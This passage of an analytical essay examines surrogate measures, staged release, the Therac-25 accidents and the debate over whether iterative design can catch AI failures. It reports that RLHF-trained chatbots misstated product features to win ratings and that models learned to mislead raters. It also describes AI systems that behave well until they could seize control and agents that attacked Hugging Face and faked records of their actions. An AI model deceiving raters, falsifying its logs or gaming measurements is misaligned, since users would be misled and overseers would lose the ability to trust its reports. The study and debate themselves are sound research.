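Athey and colleagues try to make surrogates more reliable by combining several, since one may capture what another misses. Their method uses two datasets. The first comes from the new experiment and records who received the treatment and everyone's early measurements, but not yet the late outcome. The second records both the early measurements and the late outcome for other people, but need not show who received the treatment.

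From the second set, the researchers work out how to predict the late outcome from the early measurements. They then apply this formula to everyone in the experiment. The predicted value is the *surrogate index*, and the estimated long-term effect is

average index in the treatment group − average index in the control group

For example, suppose an experiment finds that smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In older records, each point in mathematics goes with a 0.5-point higher graduation rate, and each point in reading with a 0.3-point higher rate. The estimated effect on graduation is then 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.6 percentage points, years before any of the pupils could graduate. (These numbers are invented.)

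The method depends on three assumptions. The treatment and control groups must be comparable, which random assignment ensures on average. Taken together, the early measurements must meet Prentice's condition. The relationship between early measurements and late outcomes must be the same in both sets of data.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California, using 36 quarters of results from four places. They set aside the long-term results from Riverside, as if those nine years had not yet passed. They ignored who had received the training in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. An index built from the first six quarters of data gave an estimate close to the actual long-term effect in Riverside.

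The estimate for employment also had a standard error 35% smaller than the one obtained by waiting. To get the same precision from the real nine-year outcomes, the experiment would have needed about 2.4 times as many participants (1/0.65²). The error is smaller because the index ignores changes in people's later lives that the early measurements don't predict. But if the training affects those changes directly, the index will miss that effect, and the small standard error will make the wrong estimate look more certain.

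Surrogate indices have a mixed record elsewhere. Across nine long-running trials in development economics, they underestimated positive long-term effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average. An index would probably have done far worse in CAST, because the non-fatal signs it could have included did not differ between the groups.

Researchers can't test Prentice's condition with these two sets of data alone, because neither contains both the treatment and the late outcome. The test requires an earlier study that ran long enough to measure the late outcome. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a "library" of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies of the same kind of programme. A post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog warns about the third assumption, suggesting that Mexican records may be a poor guide to how early employment predicts later employment in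 Guatemala. Hidden variables can also bias the estimate. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) proposes a way to correct for them by using other variables as stand-ins.

A library would be harder to build for AI systems. At the pace of 2025, about six generations of models would come out during six quarters of follow-up, and each might change what an early measurement means.

### Much more code, slightly more software

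In programming, the amount of code a developer writes is easy to measure within a week, but the software's value to its users takes much longer to show. Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who appeared not to use AI at the time of adoption might have been using it privately.

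They distinguish three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. The table gives the combined effect of all three, 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Stage of production | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
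| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. The release figure excludes agents that work alone because they can't release software directly, as Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity*. A forecast that assumed a fixed number of releases per commit would have predicted six times the actual increase. Commits may have been a reasonable surrogate for software output before AI tools, but the tools changed the relationship between the two.

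Demirer and colleagues then looked at app stores. The number of new apps in Apple's store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. Downloads of new Android apps were also flat, and downloads of new Chrome extensions kept falling.

The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. Demirer and colleagues conclude from figures like these that the new apps are not giving users better matches for their tastes. That conclusion seems too strong, because if the number of new apps doubled, the number with at least ten ratings would still have grown by a third, even as their share fell from 21% to 14%.

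We also don't know how much of the gap will close with time. It may exist partly because people still have to review, test and polish what the tools produce. Demirer and colleagues fit a model in which output at each stage depends on the incoming code and human work. In the fitted model, even an unlimited supply of code would raise output at the next stage by only about 59% if the human work stayed the same. Waiting would not remove that bottleneck, although tools that take over more of the later stages might.

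The other possibility is that users need time to discover new apps and developers need time to improve them. The data cover barely a year of agentic coding tools, and Demirer and colleagues say they can't tell whether the new apps are worse or users just haven't found them yet. Downloads and ratings in the first three months are surrogates for the outcome that matters, though much closer ones than lines of code. An app that becomes useful to a hospital in its second year will look like a failure in these figures.

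### Showing raters a simulated future

Developers train many chatbots through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare the chatbot's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. The raters usually judge an answer before anyone has acted on it, so they have to predict whether the advice will turn out well. Because the chatbot's own words influence that prediction, it can earn a good rating by making a bad purchase sound attractive.

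In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose showing raters a simulation of what happens next. Their main test was a shopping chatbot that could see the prices and features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. Each customer had one requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Otherwise the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

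Another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played both the customer and the rater during training. In one version, the rater judged the conversation straight away. In the other, it first saw a simulated outcome of the purchase, such as whether the product met the requirement. With immediate ratings, one small model had an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' actual score was −0.71. It had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. With simulated hindsight, satisfaction fell to 0.41 and the actual score rose to 0.18.

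Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots with 200 people. Each person used one chatbot for an imaginary purchase and rated the chatbot. The researchers then told buyers whether the product really met their requirement and asked everyone to rate the chatbot again.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
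| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual score of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (product returned) | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots' first ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have seen no reason to prefer the better chatbot. The second ratings are good evidence because people gave them after receiving real information about the products, not another simulation. But people were buying imaginary goods in a study that took about five minutes, and each product either had the required feature or did not.

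The evidence that the simulated raters resemble people is more limited. In a separate study, the model's preference matched that of the majority of human participants in all ten scenarios. With so few scenarios, that result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a disagreement rate as high as 26%.

Even in hindsight, customers can also judge only by what they have learned. In one conversation, a chatbot trained this way told a customer that only a $950 dishwasher had the adjustable racks she needed, but a $770 model had them too. She bought the $950 model and got the racks she had asked for, so the simulated outcome gave her no reason to complain.

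### The objection that the simulation is also AI output

A simulated outcome comes from an AI system, so it may contain the same mistakes as the advice. Liang and colleagues reply that the simulator does not have to be accurate to remove the incentive to mislead. If the simulator isn't given the chatbot's sales talk, exaggeration can't improve the simulated outcome. When they used the chatbot's own underlying model as the simulator, the customers' score was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the larger simulator and −0.71 for immediate ratings.

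This addresses the problem of persuasion well, but it does not make the simulation an independent check. If a model has wrongly learned that a bolt will hold 250 kilonewtons, it may recommend the bolt and then simulate a bridge that stays up. The rater would approve, because the same error produced both the advice and the simulated outcome. In the shopping tests, the outcome depended mostly on facts in a product table. An AI system trained on the medical literature of 1987 would have had no such table for encainide. It would probably have learned that extra heartbeats were dangerous and that doctors suppressed them, and shown raters a simulated patient who lived.

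Long delays also require long simulations. Liang and colleagues give a bound on how much a rater can misjudge the difference between two options by looking only *N* steps ahead:

γ^(*N*+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

Here γ is the weight given to each step relative to the one before it. With monthly steps and γ = 0.99, looking one year ahead misses 88% of the largest possible difference, and looking twenty years ahead misses 9%. The bound does not include errors in the simulation, which would probably grow over twenty years.

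A developer can at least treat the simulated outcomes as dated predictions and compare a random sample of them with what later happens. This might take a few weeks for a chatbot that recommends televisions, but would require another trial like CAST for one that recommends heart drugs.

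## Harm that cannot be undone before it is seen

The trial of heart drugs produced a clear result, and doctors could stop prescribing encainide and flecainide, but they could not bring back the patients who had died. Premise 5 requires that people learn the outcome while correction is still possible. When each failure is permanent, a correction protects only later users, so people are harmed even when the check works. The amount of harm depends on how often the system fails, how much people use it and how long the failures go unrecognised.

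### The cost of a detection lag

For a system that fails at a steady rate,

expected harm before correction = failure rate × uses per day × detection lag

Suppose pharmacists use an AI system a million times a day to check prescriptions. Once in 100,000 uses it approves a fatal combination of drugs, and it takes 60 days for anyone to trace a death to the system. The expected number of deaths is

(1/100,000) × 1,000,000 × 60 = 600

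This assumes that the company withdraws the system as soon as someone traces the first death. Each further day would cost ten more lives.

A company can reduce the number of deaths through *staged release*, in which a small share of users get the system first and the rest get it only if nothing goes wrong. In a 60-day trial with 1% of users, the expected number of deaths is 6. If the failures are independent, the chance of seeing at least one death is 1 − e⁻⁶, or 99.8%. With 0.05% of users, the expected number falls to 0.3, but the chance of seeing a death falls to 26%.

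| Share of users in the trial | Expected deaths in the trial | Chance of at least one | Expected deaths in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 99.8% | 7.5 |
| 0.5% | 3 | 95% | 33 |
| 0.05% | 0.3 | 26% | 445 |

The last column assumes that the company releases the system to everyone after a trial without deaths, and that the full release runs for 60 days before anyone recognises the problem. The smallest trial kills the fewest people while it lasts, but about three times in four no one dies during it, and the company goes on to release the harmful system to everyone. At this failure rate, total deaths are lowest when the trial covers about 1.1% of users.

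The company doesn't know the failure rate in advance, which is a reason to run the trial in several stages. If the system killed someone once in 1,000 uses, a trial with 1% of users would kill about 600 people. A trial with 0.05% would kill about 30 and would still almost certainly reveal the problem. The company can therefore use a tiny first stage to detect common failures before using larger stages to find rare ones.

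A 95% chance of seeing a failure requires about three expected cases, as in the rule of three, however many stages there are. A smaller release spreads those cases over a longer time. The percentages also assume that someone recognises every case, but six deaths in six towns may look like ordinary deaths. After the trial, the company has to wait for the detection lag to pass before it can report that it found no failures.

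### Where staged release fails

Some harm appears only at full scale. Suppose an AI system charges electric cars whenever power is cheapest. A trial with 1% of a city's cars has no noticeable effect on the grid, but when the system controls all of them, hundreds of thousands start charging in the same minute and the grid fails. Extrapolating from the trial would have wrongly predicted no failures.

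Staging also fails when a single case is catastrophic. Three wrong refunds are an acceptable way to learn about a fault, but nobody would accept a test expected to cause three pandemics. The evidence then has to come from a setting where failure does little damage, such as a simulation or a test of one component, or from a near miss that people take seriously.

People may also need several cases before they believe what they are seeing, even if the harm is visible on a patient's skin.

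### The Therac-25 overdoses

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). It had no AI, but hospital staff relied on its software to report how much radiation a patient had received. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstruct six massive overdoses that occurred between June 1985 and January 1987 among only eleven machines in US and Canadian hospitals.

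The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. For electron treatment, magnets spread the beam. To make X-rays, the machine fired a beam with about 100 times as much current at a target, and a filter absorbed much of the resulting radiation. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. If the stronger beam came on with the wrong equipment in its path, it could burn through the patient.

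On 21 March 1986 a man came to a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, for 180 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) of electron treatment to his back. The operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to "e". One part of the software had already read the first entry and prepared the beam for X-rays, while another part read the correction and set the turntable for electrons. The software did not compare the two settings, and the screen displayed "verified" and "beam ready".

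When the operator turned on the beam, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". The display showed a dose of 6 units instead of the 202 she had requested, so she pressed the key to proceed. The patient had felt something like an electric shock or hot coffee on his back, and he was getting up to find help when the beam came on again. The video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so the operator learned that something was wrong only when he pounded on the door. Later simulations gave possible doses of 16,500 to 25,000 rads. The patient lost the use of his left arm, both legs and his voice, and died of complications five months later.

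Leveson and Turner attribute the low reading to the ion chambers that measured the dose. The intense beam saturated them, so they indicated a small dose. These sensors worked well enough in ordinary treatments, but the fault that burned the patient also made them fail. They were therefore not an independent check, although they were physical instruments and nobody had designed them to give false readings.

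### Why people did not believe the injuries

The Tyler accident was the fourth of the six.

| Accident | Machine's record of the dose | Injury | First explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | No printout | Burns; loss of a breast and the use of an arm | Her cancer, or a normal reaction |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | "No dose", five times | Severe damage to the hip | A faulty switch |
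| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | Not reported | Striped burn and a chronic ulcer | "Cause unknown" |
| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | 6 of 202 units, twice | Paralysis and death | Electric shock |
| Tyler, April 1986 | "Malfunction 54" | Brain damage and death | Overdose |
| Yakima, January 1987 | 7 rads, all from earlier test exposures | Burned chest and death | Overdose |

In Marietta, the patient told the technician "You burned me", and the technician said that was impossible. The hospital's physicist asked AECL, the machine's manufacturer, whether the beam could come on without the magnets spreading it. Three days later, AECL's engineers told him it could not. He later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, compared with a typical dose of about 200. Her doctors had never seen an overdose of that size, and they kept sending her back to the same machine.

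Operators had learned to ignore warnings because harmless faults were so frequent. A therapist at one clinic reported about 40 apparent underdoses on some days. The Tyler centre had also treated more than 500 patients in two years without a serious accident, but by the rule of three, that record rules out only serious accident rates above about one patient in 170.

AECL's analysis made an overdose seem even less likely. The company excluded programming errors from its safety study, yet put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹. After the Hamilton accident, it could not reproduce the fault, but it changed the switch it suspected and told hospitals that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude". The physicist at Yakima later cited that claim to explain why staff there had not believed an overdose caused the woman's striped burn. They had looked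 for other causes and X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes.

The hospitals also did not have each other's evidence. At the time, American law required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report such injuries. AECL had known about the Hamilton case for months when it wrote to Yakima that there had apparently been no similar cases. The Tyler physicist says the company told him much the same.

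### How measurements settled the matter

After the first Tyler accident, AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine but could not reproduce the malfunction. An independent firm ruled out an electrical fault, and the centre put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator made the same quick correction while treating a man with skin cancer on his face. The man felt "fire" and died three weeks later.

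The centre's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and asked the operator to repeat what she had done. According to Leveson and Turner, he and the operator found that the fault appeared only when somebody edited the entries quickly. Hager practised until he could produce it at will, then measured the beam. His first reading was about 804 rads, but he realised that his ion chamber had saturated. After he extended its range, he measured more than 4,000. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault until he told them how quickly to type. They then measured 25,000 rads at the centre of the beam.

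The evidence from the second Yakima accident survived by luck, because an operator had forgotten to remove a piece of film from under the patient. The hospital's physicist exposed new film with the turntable in the wrong position, and it appeared to match the original. This time a different software fault was responsible. A counter returned to zero on every 256th pass through a routine, and the software then skipped its check of the turntable.

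Five patients were injured in the ten months from the first overdose to Hager's measurements. A sixth was injured nine months later. According to an AECL manager, the changes planned after the Tyler accidents would have prevented this one, but nobody had installed them yet. The lag in the formula should therefore run until people repair or stop the system, not just until they know what is wrong.

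The older Therac-20 had the fault that caused the fatal Tyler accidents, but it never injured anyone. At the University of Chicago, its fuses blew whenever a new class of students began to use it. Frank Borger, the physicist there, eventually traced the blown fuses to the students' unusual ways of editing entries. The Therac-20 had separate protective circuits that kept the beam off, so the same mistake only blew a fuse.

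AECL later added a circuit to the Therac-25 that stopped the beam after a single pulse if the radiation was too high, so the harm no longer depended on how long people took to find the fault. An official at the US Food and Drug Administration wrote that he could not be certain every software problem was gone, but was confident that the new features would prevent catastrophic consequences.

### Wentworth's argument and the fusion generator

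A protective circuit works only if its designers know what to measure, such as radiation. Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* is partly about dangers that nobody knows to look for. Wentworth expects people to survive if they can see AI's problems and fix them step by step, a process he calls *iterative design*. He concludes that a catastrophe would generally happen where this process fails, so people trying to prevent one should concentrate on those cases. The process might fail because AI abilities jump suddenly, a system behaves well to deceive its developers, or the harm is slow, as it was with leaded petrol.

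Physical testing might also fail as a check because nobody asks the right question. Wentworth imagines asking a future AI to design a cheap fusion generator that he could build in his garage. The generator works as he hoped, and he shares the plans online. But he never asked whether someone could easily turn the design into a bomb. If he had, the AI would have told him that they could. The device passed every test anyone thought to run, and more tests of its power output would not have revealed the danger.

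Wentworth argues against relying on an AI to suggest the questions. In his example, a medieval lord watches an enemy make gunpowder from dung, coal and brimstone. One AI warns him that the powder will explode, and another says the ceremony lets the enemy see from afar. The lord doesn't know enough chemistry to judge between them. He could test the powder, but only by following instructions he doesn't understand from an AI he has no reason to trust.

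The fusion example is a little unfair to engineers, since a nuclear regulator would surely ask about bombs, but experts do miss important questions. AECL, for example, left software errors out of the safety study of a radiotherapy machine that depended on software. The fusion example also shows that a harmless-looking step can be irreversible. Once thousands of people have copied a file, nobody can recall it the way a manufacturer can recall eleven radiotherapy machines.

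Even if Wentworth is right about where catastrophes would occur, we can't infer from that how likely they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that iterative design fails in 10% of possible futures. Half of those end in catastrophe, as do 1% of the others. The total risk is 5.9%, and 85% of it comes from futures where iteration fails, as Wentworth expects. If iteration fails in only 1% of futures, the total risk is about 1.5%, and two-thirds of it comes from futures where people could have seen and corrected the problem but might not have acted in time, as with the last Therac-25 patient. In that case, it would make more sense to work on getting people to act on warnings.

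### The dispute over the first critical try

Iteration could also fail for products in use but succeed in test environments that researchers build to provoke the same failures safely, so futures may not divide into those where iteration works and those where it fails. Hager provoked a failure safely on a small scale when he reproduced Malfunction 54 with no patient in the room. But test environments might leave out whatever causes the real failure.

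A related dispute began with Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, which compares today's AI methods with the sigmoid functions in early neural networks. Sigmoids were complicated and fragile, and researchers took decades to discover and adopt a much simpler function that worked better. Yudkowsky expects humanity to make its "first critical try" at controlling very powerful AI with similarly poor methods, because the better ones will not have been found.

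Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, agrees with Yudkowsky that people must get AI right on the first critical try, but rejects the claim that they can learn nothing useful from experiments and failures before it. He thinks Yudkowsky often conflates the two claims. Similarly, a footbridge has to hold on the day it opens, but its engineer can test bolts until they break beforehand.

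Christiano argues that researchers can learn in advance because they already have small models of how AI systems go wrong, and standards for understanding the systems' inner workings that they can't yet meet. He also expects AI abilities to grow fairly gradually, while Yudkowsky expects sharp gains. If Christiano is right, people would have experience with systems that did slightly less impressive things before any system could overpower humanity with advanced technology.

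Christiano still sees a danger, because he thinks companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving the underlying problem, so they may not have to solve it until it is too late. A bridge builder whose bolts keep breaking has to find better ones, but an AI company may succeed with a product that has a hidden fault. He thinks this makes the problem much harder for institutions but not much harder for science.

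### Could careful iteration succeed?

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) tests Wentworth's argument on a deliberately favourable case. Its author imagines an AI system roughly equivalent to a thousand very clever people working together at high speed. Developers have trained it to be *corrigible* (to accept correction and shutdown), but the training has flaws. Specialists examine its internal workings, set traps for bad behaviour and control how many copies run, then try to remove the flaws step by step. The author agrees with Wentworth that this would probably fail, but thinks nobody can know in advance that it will.

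The post includes a rough estimate. It gives a 25% chance that a jump in ability ruins the attempt, a 50% chance that deception does, and a 70% chance that confusion about what corrigibility means does. The chance of avoiding all three is then

0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 0.11

The author calls this thinking out loud. The multiplication also assumes the dangers are independent. If the same careful habits protect against all three, the chance of success could be as high as 30% with the same inputs. If avoiding one danger makes another more likely, the chance could be close to zero.

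In the comments, Wentworth objects that training rewards what a system produces, not how it thinks. A system could learn to write convincing reports that it had searched its own mind for bad intentions without ever searching. More generally, he thinks people who use something easy to observe as evidence of something hidden usually fail to measure what they think they are measuring. He grants that some fields make progress anyway, for example because enough customers can recognise a bad product.

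The post's author answers a similar objection with the example of a beaver. If someone suspects that beavers build dams to stop the sound of running water, they can play the sound through a speaker and see whether a beaver builds over it. Behaviour can be evidence of what an animal wants. But a capable AI system, unlike a beaver, might know that it is in an experiment.

The dispute over A-Lab partly supports both sides. A-Lab's software made the kind of mistake Wentworth describes, and outside chemists found it. But the chemists knew which X-ray peak to look for, and researchers studying an AI system's motives don't have that advantage.

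### Why cars are easier to test

Karnofsky's *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* compares AI with cars. A company crashes test cars into walls, which predicts real crashes fairly well. Drivers then try the car where there is little traffic, which is likely to reveal a faulty steering wheel. If something still goes wrong on the road, it usually leads to a handful of accidents, a recall and a better design. Karnofsky admits this is simplified, but Cruise's recall after the San Francisco collision fits it fairly well.

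He gives four reasons why AI may be different. Three of them concern whether a test resembles the situation that matters:

- An AI system may behave well while people control it but not once it could take control from them. Karnofsky compares this to King Lear, who learned what his daughters were like only after he had given them his kingdom.
- Today's systems may be too limited to show the behaviour that researchers want to study, much as mice are an imperfect guide to human medicine.
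- Systems far more capable than people may behave in ways that nobody can anticipate.

His remaining reason is that a system may learn to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up.

The problem of limited systems has shrunk. When Karnofsky wrote, there were few examples of AI systems that seemed to deceive their supervisors. In 2026, some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face faked records of their actions, so researchers can now study such behaviour directly. Karnofsky expected this problem to be temporary, but he worried that little time might remain once it ended.

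Better experiments help less with the King Lear problem. A crash test can use a wall as hard as one on the street, but developers can't safely give an AI system a real chance to take control just to see what it does. If the chance is fake, the system may notice.

### Slow adoption as protection

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to transform the economy and society over decades. They distinguish between new AI methods, the applications built with them, and the adoption of those applications, each of which moves at its own pace. According to Basis Point Insight's *Artificial Intelligence*, they present evidence that AI spreads slowly where safety matters and that many systems in use still rely on decades-old statistical tools. A legal scholar writes in a Jotwell review that Narayanan and Kapoor consider new laws against catastrophic AI harm premature because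 they would aim at the wrong targets.

Slow adoption works like a staged release that nobody has to plan. Suppose use of the prescription checker grows steadily to a million a day over ten years. The first death would come after about a month. If someone traced it 60 days later, about 10 people would have died instead of 600. Companies would also have years to correct failures that appear only when use is widespread.

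Slow adoption limits harm, but it also limits the evidence of harm. Only eleven Therac-25 machines were installed, which was one reason each hospital thought its injury was the first. A single catastrophic failure may not require wide adoption. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a developer's own tests, so slow adoption by hospitals or banks gave no protection against them.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that there are gaps between what AI systems can do, how reliably they do it and how quickly organisations adopt them, but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor use these gaps to play down AI's likely impact. Both sides can be right about different risks. Slow adoption protects people well against a fault that harms one customer at a time, but poorly against a fault that needs only one powerful system to cause harm.

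### Which disagreements are empirical

Some of these disputes depend on things people can measure. Christiano's hope depends on whether lessons from weaker systems still apply to stronger ones. Researchers could correct a fault in one model, write down whether they expect the correction to work in the next, and then check. A long run of successes would support him, while repeated surprises after jumps in ability would support Wentworth and Yudkowsky.

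Researchers can also test whether people can judge an AI's warnings. Christiano thinks that checking an answer is much easier than producing one in almost every field, while the medieval lord in Wentworth's example can't check at all. An experimenter could show non-experts two conflicting AI explanations of a problem that experts have already solved, and count how often the non-experts choose the correct one. Researchers can also measure how fast AI is adopted, although an average over the whole economy would be a poor guide to the most dangerous uses.

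Other disagreements are about what to do before the evidence arrives. The 2025 post argues that anyone who calls safe iteration impossible is making a strong claim and needs strong evidence for it. Someone deciding whether to build the system could reasonably demand strong evidence that it is safe instead. Better measurements would not settle this disagreement, because it is about who should bear the risk. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor note that opposing worldviews can each seem obviously true to the people who hold them. They also find it strange that one disappointing product, GPT-5, led some readers towards their view.

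How an AI system would behave if it had a real opportunity to take control is also an empirical question, but the only direct test could be the catastrophe itself. Indirect evidence from weaker systems and staged opportunities can change estimates of how likely the system is to try. How much those estimates should change depends on whether the system can tell that the opportunity is staged.

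## Systems trained or selected on the measured outcome

A system that recognises a staged opportunity can behave well until the test ends. A system that doesn't recognise it can still end up with faults that tests miss, because its developers kept changing it until the tests came out well. Premise 6 excludes both possibilities by requiring that the error is undirected and that nobody trained, chose or rewarded the system for good measurements. Companies rarely meet the second condition, because they usually choose which AI systems to keep by their scores.

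### Three failures in one factory

Suppose an AI system runs a fertiliser plant. A scale under the conveyor belt weighs everything that leaves the drier, and the company uses the daily reading as its measure of output. The company wants dry fertiliser that helps crops grow, but the scale also weighs any water left in the product.

The system may have the wrong nitrogen content for one ingredient, which makes the fertiliser too weak. This error is undirected, and the scale fails to detect it only by bad luck. A different mistake might have jammed the mixer and lowered the reading at once.

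Alternatively, the company may try 100 versions of the system and keep the one with the highest reading. Some versions happen to run the drier too cool, which leaves more water in the fertiliser and raises the reading. None of them contains any information about the scale, and the company didn't mean to select for water. This is *selection on a measure*, which means training, choosing or rewarding systems by a measured result. It favours whatever raises the measurement, whether or not anyone intended it.

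The system may also learn how the scale works and choose its actions by their expected effect on the reading itself. If it adjusts when the company changes the check, this is adaptive corruption.

| | After the company adds a moisture sensor | In an unannounced laboratory test |
|---|---|---|
| Undirected error | The sensor catches some errors, and the rest stay as they were | The error appears at its usual rate |
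| Selection on the reading | Wet versions lose their advantage, and further selection favours whatever both instruments miss | The error appears more often than the instruments suggest |
| A system that aims at the reading | The system looks for another way to raise the number | The error appears, unless the system can tell that a test is coming |

A system without lasting goals can still belong in the last row if it aims at a score within a single task, as some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face apparently did. Selection can act even on a system that doesn't aim at a score, because the company keeps some versions and discards others. In systems without lasting goals, premise 6 is therefore most likely to fail through selection.

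### How much of a measured gain is real

Selection on a flawed reading still does some good. Let *V* be a version's true output of dry fertiliser and *G* the amount by which the scale overstates it, so that the reading is *V* + *G*. Suppose the true outputs vary between versions with a standard deviation of 4 tonnes a day and the overstatements with a standard deviation of 3 tonnes. If the two are unrelated and normally distributed, the readings have a standard deviation of √(4² + 3²) = 5 tonnes. When the company keeps the version with the highest reading, its expected advantage over an average version is

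reading: 5*k*

true output: (4²/5) *k*

overstatement: (3²/5) *k*

Here *k* is the number of standard deviations by which the best reading typically exceeds the average. It is about 0.56 for two versions, 2.51 for 100 and 3.85 for 10,000.

| Versions compared | Rise in the reading | Rise in true output | Rise in the overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 tonnes | 1.8 tonnes | 1.0 tonne |
| 100 | 12.5 tonnes | 8.0 tonnes | 4.5 tonnes |
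| 10,000 | 19.3 tonnes | 12.3 tonnes | 6.9 tonnes |

Almost two-thirds of the gain is real, so the company is right to think that its method works. The other 36% is water, even though the average version had no such bias. Measuring again could reveal a winner's curse that came from chance, but it won't reveal this error, because the water will still be there and will produce the same high reading. The company needs a different instrument to detect it.

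The real share of the measured gain shrinks as the plant improves. Once engineers have removed the obvious faults, the remaining versions may differ in true output by only 1 tonne. With 100 versions, selection then raises the reading by 7.9 tonnes but true output by only 0.8 tonnes. Selection can reduce true output if the versions that leave in more water also make less fertiliser. With these figures, that happens when the correlation between *V* and *G* is below −1/3.

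The same formula explains why testing a bolt in a machine gives such a good measure. If the overstatement varied by only half a tonne while true output varied by 4 tonnes, more than 98% of the gain would be real. Selection does little harm when a reading captures almost everything that matters and the instrument is hard to disturb.

### The software executive

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* illustrates selection with a software company. An executive worried about faults pays developers for changes that reduce the rate of error messages on his dashboard, and docks their pay for changes that increase it. Wentworth expects the developers to stop their programs from reporting problems. The dashboard then improves, while the customers' experience stays the same at first and probably gets worse later as undetected problems accumulate.

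Suppose the software begins with 100 faults, of which 80 produce messages and 20 are silent. The scheme removes 72 of the 80, or 90%, from the dashboard. The developers may have repaired all 72, or they may have repaired 36 and silenced the other 36.

| Faults | At the start | All repaired | Half repaired, half silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a message | 80 | 8 | 8 |
| Silent | 20 | 20 | 56 |
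| Total | 100 | 28 | 64 |
| Silent share | 20% | 71% | 88% |

The executive sees eight faults either way. Even if the developers are completely honest, most of the remaining faults are silent, because the scheme gave nobody a reason to look for silent ones. The software has improved, but the executive's way of finding its remaining faults is now much less reliable.

Wentworth says the developers don't need to consciously hide anything. Some may have habits that produce fewer messages, and a bonus scheme will reward those habits.

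One objection is that companies create such incentives all the time, and the world has survived. Wentworth replies that large organisations are notorious for hiding problems, which often become public only after a disaster, and that humanity survived because it was hard to destroy the whole species with 20th-century technology. This answers the objection about extinction, but the objection still has some force for ordinary faults, since customers can complain or leave even when the dashboard looks perfect. The executive would lose much of that protection if he also paid his staff to reduce complaints.

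### When people are the instrument

Wentworth regards reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings, as another form of the executive's scheme. It fixes some problems, but it also favours mistakes that raters systematically overlook. He stresses that this happens even if the system has little ability, because making such mistakes takes no skill.

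*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the method as using *reward models*, which developers train on human judgements of a model's outputs. The raters therefore don't judge every answer themselves. An AI system does part of the measuring, and training can favour answers that exploit its mistakes as well as the raters'.

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested the concern about raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained language models for human approval on difficult reading questions and programming problems, without asking them to mislead anyone, and then had people judge the answers within a few minutes. Training made the models' answers more convincing but no more accurate. People's rate of accepting wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems.

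Those models are now old, and the evaluators had little time, so the figures are not an estimate of how often people approve bad answers today. They do show that selection can shift a model's errors toward ones that evaluators miss, without any instruction to deceive. A rater with an hour and the right reference books would miss fewer errors, but she would cost much more, and training would still favour the errors she missed.

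Wentworth calls this kind of training "uniquely terrible" because it is the only alignment method he knows that makes problems less visible. I expect any training on a visible result to have some of the same effect.

 The fertiliser plant uses no human ratings, for example, and its scale has a blind spot too.

### Christiano on goals that are easy to measure

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) extends this concern from single systems to a whole society. If he wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, he can try many approaches and keep the ones that work. He can't use the same method to help Bob decide whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society Bob wants, because no quick result shows which advice was good. AI makes trial and error far more powerful, so it will help most with goals that people can measure quickly.

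Progress on goals that are harder to measure then lags. Wentworth quotes several of Christiano's examples, including that reducing reported crime is easier to measure than preventing crime, and that raising someone's reported satisfaction is easier to measure than helping her live a good life. At first, the measured outcome and the harder goal mostly improve together. For example, police who prevent burglaries also receive fewer reports of them. Under stronger pressure to improve the measured outcome, it can improve without the harder goal, and police may end up discouraging reports and creating a false sense of security.

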